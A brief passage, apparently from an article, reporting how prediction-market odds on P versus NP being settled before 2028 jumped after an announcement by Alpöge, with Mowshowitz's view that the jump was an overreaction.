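Even within mathematics, it is unclear how far to raise the estimates. Mowshowitz reports that in the week after Alpöge's announcement, prediction-market odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP, another Millennium Prize problem, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz thought 5% was too low but the jump was an overreaction.
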